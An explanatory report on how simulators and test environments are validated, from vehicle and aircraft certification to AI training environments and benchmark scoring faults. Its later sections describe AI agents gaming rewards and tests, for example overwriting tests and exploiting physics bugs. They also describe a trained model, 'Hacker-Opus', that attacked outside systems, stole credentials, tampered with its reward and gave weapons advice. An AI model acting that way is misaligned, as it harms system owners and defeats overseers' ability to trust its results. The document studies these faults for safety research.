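Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of vehicle in the European Union, a national authority has to approve it. For fully automated vehicles, part of the evidence can come from simulation, because nobody can stage every dangerous situation on a test track. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for the "virtual toolchain", the combined simulation tools used to produce this evidence.

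The manufacturer does most of the checking. It verifies and validates the simulation and identifies the parameters that most affect the results. It has to store every version that produced data for certification. If the simulation includes chance events, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly. If the results are uncertain, it adds a safety margin. It records all this evidence in a "simulation handbook", which it maintains for as long as it uses the toolchain. The authority assesses the handbook and may run physical tests of its own. The outcome defines the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may rely on simulation.

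These rules leave more to the developer than the FAA's do. The FAA publishes tolerances for its tests, whereas an EU manufacturer proposes how closely its simulation must match reality and justifies that choice to the authority. Some flexibility is hard to avoid because manufacturers may simulate things as different as a parking manoeuvre and a radar signal in heavy rain. However, a manufacturer under commercial pressure has a reason to propose a threshold that its simulator already meets.

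After approval, the manufacturer has to show the authority each year that its vehicles perform on the road consistently with what it found before launch. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added safety requirements for automated valet parking so that authorities can approve such vehicles beyond the previous limit of 1,500 registrations per type each year, but it left the simulation rules unchanged.

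The United Nations has taken a similar approach. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver-assistance systems, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The GlobalAutoRegs database (2026) lists the new regulation as number 185.

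CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries voted on identical texts under two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, so they have yet to be tested in practice.

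UN News (2026) reported that the rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. rFpro, which sells driving simulators, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft for the 1998 agreement would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's limitations and numerical error, and to explain any difference between simulated and real results. The draft also called for periodic independent audits of the manufacturer's safety management, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

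### Military models

In the US military, the organisation that will use a simulation's results normally accredits it. For operational tests, which show whether a weapon works under realistic combat conditions, a test agency independent of the office buying the weapon does this. Engineers validate the simulation against live tests where they can. For enemy weapons, they often have to use intelligence estimates, which are harder to check because engineers can't get a rival's newest missile to measure it. If the purpose or the model changes significantly, the organisation has to accredit the simulation again.

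An unfinished simulator can delay a programme's approval. Test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences that the F-35 fighter might face, so its operational tests included 64 missions that pilots flew in a simulator. In 2015 the Pentagon had abandoned a simulator from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, and had the Navy build another. Pilots finished the missions only in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than it had once planned. Purchases continued despite the missing test results, and Lockheed had delivered more than 900 of the aircraft before the approval.

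### Tools and laboratories

Tools other than simulators can also affect whether a product passes. In aviation, engineers follow the DO-330 standard when a software tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The standard has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, a tool that generates code needs TQL-1 because it could introduce an error into the aircraft. A tool that only checks code needs TQL-5 because at worst it could miss an existing error. If engineers also use the absence of reported errors to justify skipping a different check, the tool needs TQL-4.

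Carmakers use part 8 of ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. The EU adapted part 8 to decide how much checking a driving simulation needs. Engineers consider whether a fault in a tool could introduce a safety error or fail to detect one, and how likely another step is to prevent or catch that fault.

| Could the tool introduce or miss a safety error? | Confidence that another step would catch the fault | Tool confidence level |
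|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At the other levels, the evidence required depends on the level and on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle's system would be. Suppose a program reads the logs of brake tests and reports every stop longer than 40 metres. If an engineer also reads each log, the program is probably at TCL1. If nobody does, it is at TCL3, and engineers might test it on logs with stops they know are too long.

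Accreditation bodies assess laboratories under a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that invents a method, or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, has to validate it. It might measure samples with known values, vary the conditions slightly to see whether the results change, or compare the method with another validated method. If the laboratory later changes the method in a way that affects the validation, it has to validate the method again.

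In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their answers. A common score is:

z = (x − X)/σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the standard deviation that the organiser sets for judging the results. If a water sample contains 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.8 scores 3.6. Organisers usually treat a score beyond 3 in either direction as a sign that the laboratory must find and correct a fault.

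Accreditation bodies reassess laboratories at least every two years, in cycles of no more than five years. But a competent laboratory can still run a test that misrepresents normal use, as happened when software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them.

### The 737 MAX simulators

On March 10, 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor reading had caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew cut the power to the motor that adjusts the tail and tried to use the manual wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel extremely hard to turn.

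That May, Boeing acknowledged that its simulator software had not correctly reproduced some flight conditions, including the force needed to turn this wheel at high speed, and said it had corrected the fault. The flaw probably did not cause the crash, because few airlines had a MAX simulator and regulators had not required pilots of older 737s to train in one. But a crew that practised this emergency in the uncorrected simulator would have found it easier than in a real aircraft.

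The failure illustrates a limit of approving simulators through a list of tests. The statement a sponsor signs under Part 60 covers only the normal operating envelope, and the Ethiopian aircraft had exceeded its maximum operating speed. FAA evaluations include emergencies, but a simulator can pass every test and still inaccurately reproduce an emergency that nobody thought to test.

### One set of tests, two simulators

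Choosing a different simulator can also change the result. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The scene had a car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous situations. It ran 40 times in each simulator, for 150 minutes each time, and kept 10 scenarios per run.

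All 800 scenarios ended in a collision or near miss. Borg and colleagues called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. In PreScan, 229 of 400 scenarios were unsafe, and in Pro-SiVIC, 236 of 400 were, so the two simulators seemed to agree. The researchers then ran each set in the other simulator.

| | Found in PreScan, rerun in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, rerun in PreScan |
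|---|---|---|
| Unsafe originally | 229 | 236 |
| Still unsafe in the rerun | 78 | 212 |
| Safe originally, unsafe in the rerun | 38 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 125 | 124 |

The 400 scenarios from PreScan produced 229 failures in one simulator and 116 in the other. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the scenarios. Their algorithm looked for the closest encounters in one simulator, so even a small change in how the car or pedestrian moved in the other could make those encounters less close. That would explain why almost the same number of scenarios stopped being dangerous whichever simulator they were moved from.

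It explains PeVi's changed detections less easily. In 83 of the PreScan scenarios that remained dangerous, PeVi detected the pedestrian in one simulator but not in the other. No such reversals occurred when the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan. Borg and colleagues suggest the cause could be the simulators' models of sensors or pedestrian movement, or PeVi itself. The connection between PeVi and Pro-SiVIC also lost about a fifth of its messages, although the researchers ran each scenario there 20 times to reduce the effect. The only consistent finding about PeVi was that it failed in every scenario where the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

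The study had no test track, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator and giving most weight to results that appear across them. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) supports this advice for lane-keeping software. Two simulators combined predicted failures better than either did alone, though their predictions were checked against a third simulation, a "digital twin". The EU regulation also suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate uncertainty. But simulators that share a wrong assumption can produce the same wrong result.

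### What the approved simulators have in common

In each field, the approver accepts a simulator for a stated use and expects evidence from the real system. The evidence often comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, because few others have flown the new aircraft or driven the prototype. Approvers compensate by setting rules for the data, asking for more data or running their own tests. The FAA has refused flight data from inexperienced suppliers who left out the starting conditions or could not justify their choice of data.

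Approvers also rarely rely on simulation alone. New airline pilots fly under supervision after their simulator training, an artificial pancreas goes through human trials, and automated vehicles must also pass tests on a track and on the road. These later stages can reveal errors that the simulator missed, so approvers can tolerate some inaccuracy. This protection is weakest for rare emergencies such as the one on the Ethiopian flight. Pilots can safely practise them only in a simulator, and manufacturers have little flight data to check the simulator against.

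## How learning agents exploit errors in simulated worlds

An AI agent may go through a simulated world millions of times, and its training reinforces any behaviour that raises its score, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Exploiting a fault can become the agent's main strategy, even if people would rarely encounter that fault, as when a pilot trains in a flight simulator for years without noticing where it differs from the aircraft.

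### Training as a search for faults

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A complete run is an episode. The agent's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation, and the training algorithm keeps adjusting the policy so that actions followed by unusually high reward become more likely. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

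J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step.

A policy's score is the sum of the rewards that the simulator and scorer produce. It equals the policy's real performance on the intended task plus an error that varies from policy to policy. Engineers who check a simulator on typical runs see its typical error. Training selects for high scores, so it tends to pick policies for which the error is large and favourable. A trained agent's score can therefore be far above its real performance, even if the simulator's errors average out to zero across policies.

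Suppose a simulated robot can pass through a wall if it hits a corner at an exact angle, which happens in one random run out of 100,000. If a fault occurs with probability q per run, a tester who makes n random runs will meet it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing through the wall, the chance that at least one run does so is about 1% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 100,000. A learning agent starts with the same odds, but if passing through the wall earns reward, each success makes the next one more likely. If every round of training doubled the odds, 17 rounds would raise them from 1 in 100,000 to better than even.

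*Collision detection failure in Ant-UMaze*, a report by the user abagaria, describes how a four-legged robot in a simulated maze passed through the walls rarely at first and more reliably as training went on. The training algorithm gave a bonus for novelty, and going through a wall is one way to reach unfamiliar places. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the same sequence in language models, which found some exploits by chance, were rewarded and then used them more.

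### Simulated creatures and aircraft

Many early cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which create random variants of a design, score each one in simulation and breed from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers who had seen such algorithms do something unexpected.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. When he selected for fast swimming, some creatures twitched small body parts and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which moves everything forward in short time steps. It was accurate enough for ordinary movement, but its errors accumulated in fast movement. For the simplest vibration, a weight on a spring, the method multiplies the energy at every step by

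1 + ω²h²

where h is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of vibrations per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that vibrates once a second gains 0.4% per step, and one that vibrates ten times a second gains 39%. If Sims's simulator behaved similarly, slightly faster twitching would have brought slightly more speed, so the algorithm could reach the fault through a series of small improvements.

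In a later project by Cheney and colleagues, the robot's design determined the size of the simulator's numerical error. To save computing time, the simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The algorithm then produced robots with only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, the simulator pushed them back out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. An engineer who had checked the step size only on larger robots would have missed this. The researchers raised the minimum body size, added damping and changed how the simulator chose its time steps.

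In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. After finding no bug in the algorithm, he suspected the simulated physics. Some solutions applied a force too large for the computer's number format, and the program recorded it as zero. It therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft or pilot and gave these solutions a perfect score.

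Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how often simulators have such faults. But the faults it describes vary widely, and several had no effect on ordinary runs.

### Q*bert and hide-and-seek

Feldt could see that a score was suspiciously good, but an average can hide such a score. This nearly happened in work on the Atari game Q\*bert, in which a character hops between blocks. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained game-playing networks by repeatedly making 798 random variants and combining the best 50. One network finished the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. The game never moved on to the second level, but the blocks flashed and the score climbed to nearly a million.

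The bug did not work every time, and the network scored low in 22 of 30 games with slightly different starts. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, about what 30 games would average if eight of them scored nearly a million. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A reader who saw only the highest average would think the network played Q\*bert very well, though it usually played poorly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues noticed the bug by watching the games and did not know its cause.

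The researchers also saw a network earn points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, losing a life and winning it back each time. This strategy broke none of the game's rules, so whether it counts as a fault depends on whether the researcher wants to measure points or skilled play.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how long a fault can stay hidden. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams in a simulated area with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes after about 25 million episodes. After about 75 million more, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and after another 10 million, the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area.

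After 380 million episodes in total, seekers began to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. The researchers had thought the previous stage would be the last. The simulator let agents move themselves without touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grip it and move both itself and the box. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

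If a random episode had a one in 100 million chance of producing this trick, the chance of seeing it would be about 0.01% in 10,000 test episodes and about 98% in 380 million. The real odds varied because the trick depended on skills that both teams had learned earlier, which is another reason random testing would probably have missed it.

The scores were little help either, because rewards need not change much when both teams improve. Baker and colleagues note that a new skill doesn't always show in a team's reward. The measured movement of the boxes increased only slightly.

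### Missing contact forces in a standard benchmark

A fault can also persist even when it occurs on every run. MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that calculates how simulated bodies move and collide. The software library Gym and its successor, Gymnasium, use it for a set of robot tasks. The Farama Foundation, which maintains these tasks, says in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that they have appeared in hundreds and perhaps thousands of papers.

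In the Ant task, the agent receives 111 numbers at each step, 84 of which describe contact forces such as the push of the ground on a foot. In 2019 a user called pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that all 84 were always zero. The fault appeared when people ran the tasks with version 2.0 of MuJoCo, and the maintainers decided to require an older version. In February 2022, *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* (JamesKCS, 2022) reported the same zeros after 10 million random steps.

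The forces also affected the score. For the two-legged Humanoid robot, the reward is

reward = healthy reward + forward reward − control cost − contact cost

The contact cost is meant to penalise hard impacts, but according to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documentation, it was always zero in version 4. A robot that slammed its feet down could therefore score as well as one that walked gently. Version 5 restored the contact cost and fixed other errors. Before the fixes, the Humanoid task gave its "healthy" reward even when the robot was unhealthy, for example because it had fallen, and another robot had friction of 1.9 on one foot and 0.9 on the other.

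A glance at the numbers from one ordinary run would have revealed the missing forces. The fault probably lasted because agents still learned to walk and their scores still rose, so the results looked normal.

Users disagreed about what the error meant for published results. One argued that comparisons between methods remained valid if every method had faced the same version. Another worried that one method could beat another in the faulty version but lose to it in the correct one, so that even a fair comparison would give the wrong ranking for the intended task. Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, a copy of a later bug report, explains that the maintainers switched the forces off by default after a flawed experiment, which compared two versions of Ant that used different reward functions.

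### Environments built for safety research

In Safety Gym, OpenAI's suite for research on safe learning, simulated robots must reach goals without touching hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor that adopted the suite's three robots and adjusted two of them to reduce excessive oscillation. A shaking robot may touch more hazards, so a fault like this could distort a safety score even if no agent exploits it.

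DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) contains deliberate faults. In some of its small grid tasks, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the tasks to text and gave them to four language models without stating the goals.

| Task | Model | Visible reward | Hidden score |
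|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.64 | 41.27 |

In Absent Supervisor, all four models took a shortcut through a hazard whether or not a supervisor was present. In Boat Race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one rewarded square instead of going round the track. Qwen went round the track and earned more visible reward than GPT-5-mini, so GPT-5-mini's loop looks more like poor play than a successful exploit, though Çağatan and Zhao call it reward hacking.

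Qwen's high hidden score in the last row is falsely reassuring. The task measures whether an agent lets itself be interrupted, but Qwen's reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption square for an object to collect.

The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. The models settled on a routine that earned visible reward before they had tried the safe one. Using larger models or prompting them to explore did not solve the problem. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the experiment has an advantage over most real cases because its designers knew exactly where the faults were.

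### Anthropic's month-long freeze

Developers now train frontier models by reinforcement learning in large collections of environments, many for tasks such as programming. A set of software tests or another model may score the work, and the model being trained can earn reward by exploiting any weakness in that scorer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company built environments faster than it could check them. In February, the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier copy of the model, which removed the habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them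 again.

By spring, automated monitors were flagging problems faster than people could judge them. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It wrote a specification for environments and rewards, rebuilt its review process and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it.

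During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors. Each had to be repaired and recertified before returning to training. The true fault rate may differ, because some flags may have been mistaken and the monitors missed some faults. The certification was internal, so in ISO's terms for products it resembles a declaration by the maker.

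Human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the monitors' flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training. Even if monitors flag 90 of 100 faulty environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss only nine of those flags, 19 faulty environments stay in use. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing flags. It suspects that the faults left in training contributed to incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests.

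### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

To study what models learn from such faults, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, took an early copy of a model the size of Anthropic's Opus and trained it on 80 production environments. In each environment, either a model had cheated during real training or reviewers had found a way to cheat. The researchers called the resulting model Hacker-Opus and compared it with the copy they had started from.

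They tested Hacker-Opus in simulated incidents, where another language model made up the result of every command. In one, Hacker-Opus was told that the internet was real and that nothing outside the exercise was a permitted target. It attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, moved through a computing cluster in search of the answer key and tried to take over the scorer. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The earlier copy never carried out an unauthorised attack. Anthropic put public models of its own through the same cyber simulations, and none misbehaved as badly.

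Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved in tests that had no obvious grader or no harmful route to a high score. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. They concluded that it pursued a high score on the current task and would do harm to get one.

The experiment is good evidence that training on exploitable environments can produce severe misconduct, but weaker evidence about how much misconduct an ordinary training run produces. The researchers chose all 80 environments for their faults, whereas Anthropic filters its normal mix. They consider the result a plausible stand-in for a run without that filtering. The comparison with the earlier copy also cannot separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training. Training the same copy for as long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate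 the two. The simulated incidents were themselves test environments in which a language model invented the network's replies, and a real network might have responded differently.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that training OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on one set of exploits made them cheat more on exploits they had not seen. Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when the instructions explicitly asked them to cheat. In an earlier Anthropic study, models that learned to cheat at programming also misbehaved elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports some of the same effect in an open version of that study.

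### From training to testing

A model normally stops learning before a safety test begins, so the test does not train it to exploit a fault. But the model keeps the habits that training reinforced, and a capable model can try many approaches within one run. Evaluators may also run a test thousands of times, so even a rare fault may well appear in at least one run.

These habits are hard to detect because they may appear only when there is a score to gain. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks its grader rewards. Such a model may behave well in a test because the grader rewards good behaviour. One of the researchers behind Hacker-Opus said it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model was misaligned.

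Testers therefore need different environments for different purposes. A capability test should have no shortcuts, because a model that uses one may get credit for a skill it lacks. But a test for cheating must include a safely contained shortcut, or a model like Hacker-Opus could pass without having had a chance to cheat.

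## When the tasks or the scoring are wrong

A model can also get the wrong score without exploiting anything. Some tasks are impossible, and some scorers reject correct work or give credit when no work was done. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to look for these faults systematically. It breaks task validity (whether the task tests the right ability) and outcome validity (whether the score is correct) into specific questions.

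### What the checklist found

Zhu and colleagues gathered 17 benchmarks, mostly ones that major AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025, and assessed ten in detail. Seven failed on task validity and seven on outcome validity. All ten fell short in how they reported results, and the developers of eight had not acknowledged design weaknesses. The sample consisted of popular benchmarks, so these proportions may not hold for others, though less popular ones have probably had less scrutiny.

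| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success when the right answer is to refuse | An agent that does nothing gets 38% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The scorer searches the reply for certain text and ignores the rest | An agent that prints the whole database gets 40% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
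| WebArena (using websites) | The scorer ignores irrelevant text, and an AI judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks (using a web browser) | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from real AI systems' output, while the τ-bench figures are what trivial agents can score. A good agent would gain little from the τ-bench faults because it would refuse the forbidden requests anyway. The most extreme case was SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests, without doing any of the jobs.

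After OSWorld was released, 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks broke because its scorer looked for particular elements on web pages and the sites changed their layout, addresses or functions. An environment that passes every check at release can therefore give wrong results a year later.

In τ-bench, an agent that does nothing outscored an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35%. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 ask for something the airline's rules forbid, so the right result is an unchanged database. An agent that scores 50% has passed 25 tasks, but anywhere from six to all 25 of those could have required it to change something, and we can't tell how many from the score.

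### Repairs to τ-bench

Later audits found other faults in the same tasks. *SABER* (2025) describes airline rules that contradict each other, and retail tasks in which the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" although the account has several. It also introduces a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. On Princeton University's leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the excluded tasks had an answer key with the wrong passenger's details, some required a cancellation that the rules forbid, and some asked for flights on dates that had already passed.

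An agent that solved all 26 sound tasks and failed all 24 faulty ones would score 52% on the original set. The best agent on Princeton's list scores 58.8%, so it must have passed some of the faulty tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, since vague wording does not always affect the result.

Sierra, the company that created τ-bench, announced τ³-bench on March 18, 2026, and included users' corrections to the existing tasks. The software vendor Future AGI puts the number of corrections at more than 75 and notes that the original 2024 repository now has a warning that its tasks are out of date. Anyone comparing two τ-bench scores therefore needs to know which version each came from. Even with corrected answer keys, an agent that does nothing can still pass unless the scorer also checks its messages.

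### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Programming benchmarks seem easier to score because a program can test the result. SWE-bench gives a model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI developers then routinely reported scores on this set when they released new models.

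OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

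The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from a tool called pylint, the tests import a function named get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs.

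The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not mention, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from a later version of the software. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, presumably because these were in their training data. A model that had memorized more could therefore score higher than one that was better at programming.

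OpenAI audited only tasks that its model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks with incorrect code. As a result, 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard were wrong.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, advised other developers to do the same and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later audited SWE-Bench Pro and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 to be broken. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number may be higher.

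The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either because the tests checked too little or the models guessed or remembered the unstated requirements.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail, but anyone can compare its published examples with the original code. These faults also affect safety decisions, because OpenAI tracks how well its models can do software engineering on their own as part of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. A broken task can make a model look safer than it is, and a remembered answer can make it look more dangerous.

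### CORE-Bench after a check by hand

Correcting a benchmark's scoring can change a result substantially. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported three scores for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. The model scored 42% with the benchmark's own harness and 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming. The benchmark's developers then checked the model's answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. These corrections raised the score to 95%.

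The last change cut the apparent failure rate from 22% to 5%, so about three quarters of the failures had been the benchmark's fault. One cause was how the scorer allowed for small variations. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where a fourth run would probably fall. For three runs, the standard formula is

mean ± 4.97s

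where s is the standard deviation of the runs. Results of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 give a range from 0.66 to 0.76. But if all three runs give exactly 0.71, s is zero, and the scorer rejects an answer of 0.7100001. The scorer was strictest where the code was most reliable.

Nobody had noticed because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Most failures then were real, and few agents were good enough to reach a correct answer by an unexpected route. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports similar problems in its command-line tasks. After its maintainers corrected 28 tasks, every task was solved by at least one agent. In one of the 28, the instructions specified one database language and the tests required another.

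CORE-Bench's developers had planned to open a second, private set of papers once an agent passed 80%. The scoring errors had lowered one agent's score to 78%, and correcting them triggered the opening.

Checking only the failures biases the results, because it can find false failures but never false successes. This is a cautious approach when the benchmark measures a dangerous capability, since it can only make the model look more capable. When a pass means the model behaved well, testers need to check a sample of the passes too.

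### AI models as scorers

Many runs end in a written answer or a long series of actions that a simple program can't judge, so testers often use a language model as the judge. These judges are biased. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that judges are inconsistent in about 40% of cases when the order of the answers changes, inflate the scores of long answers by about 15%, and favour their own output by roughly 5% to 7%. The checklist therefore asks developers for evidence that a judge is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people. WebArena's developers had not checked their judge's accuracy or consistency.

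If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct for it. Suppose a judge reads transcripts and flags harmful behaviour. Let t be the true share of harmful runs, c the share of harmful runs that the judge catches and f the share of harmless runs that it wrongly flags. The observed share of flagged runs is then

observed rate = t·c + (1 − t)·f

Solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

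If the judge flags 5% of runs, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones, the true rate is

(0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.026

or 2.6%. In 1,000 runs, about 26 are harmful, and the judge catches 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 harmless runs, for a total of 50. So more than half the flags are false, even though the judge is wrong about only 3% of harmless runs.

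People often confuse these two percentages. ToolEmu, an early safety benchmark, uses a language model to imitate the tools an agent calls. Li and colleagues report that human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks, and they call the remaining 31.2% the false-positive rate. That figure is the share of flags that were wrong, like the 29 out of 50 above. The formula uses the share of harmless runs that the judge flagged, so substituting 31.2% would give a meaningless result.

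The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks when harm is rare. Suppose the 3% came from 200 harmless runs, and the judge flagged six of them. The 95% range for the false-flag rate is then about 1.4% to 6.4%, and the true rate of harm could be anything from zero to about 4.6%. To narrow that range, testers need either many more labelled runs or people to read every flagged transcript.

The catch rate is harder to measure because testers need examples of harmful runs similar to those they want the judge to catch. A judge that catches 80% of crude misconduct might catch only 40% of subtle misconduct, and the same 5% flag rate would then imply a true misconduct rate of 5.4%. ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets, takes the median verdict of four AI judges and leaves out any judge from the same family as the model under test. This reduces favouritism,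 but the judges can still all miss the same subtle harm.

### Safety benchmarks with unstated rules

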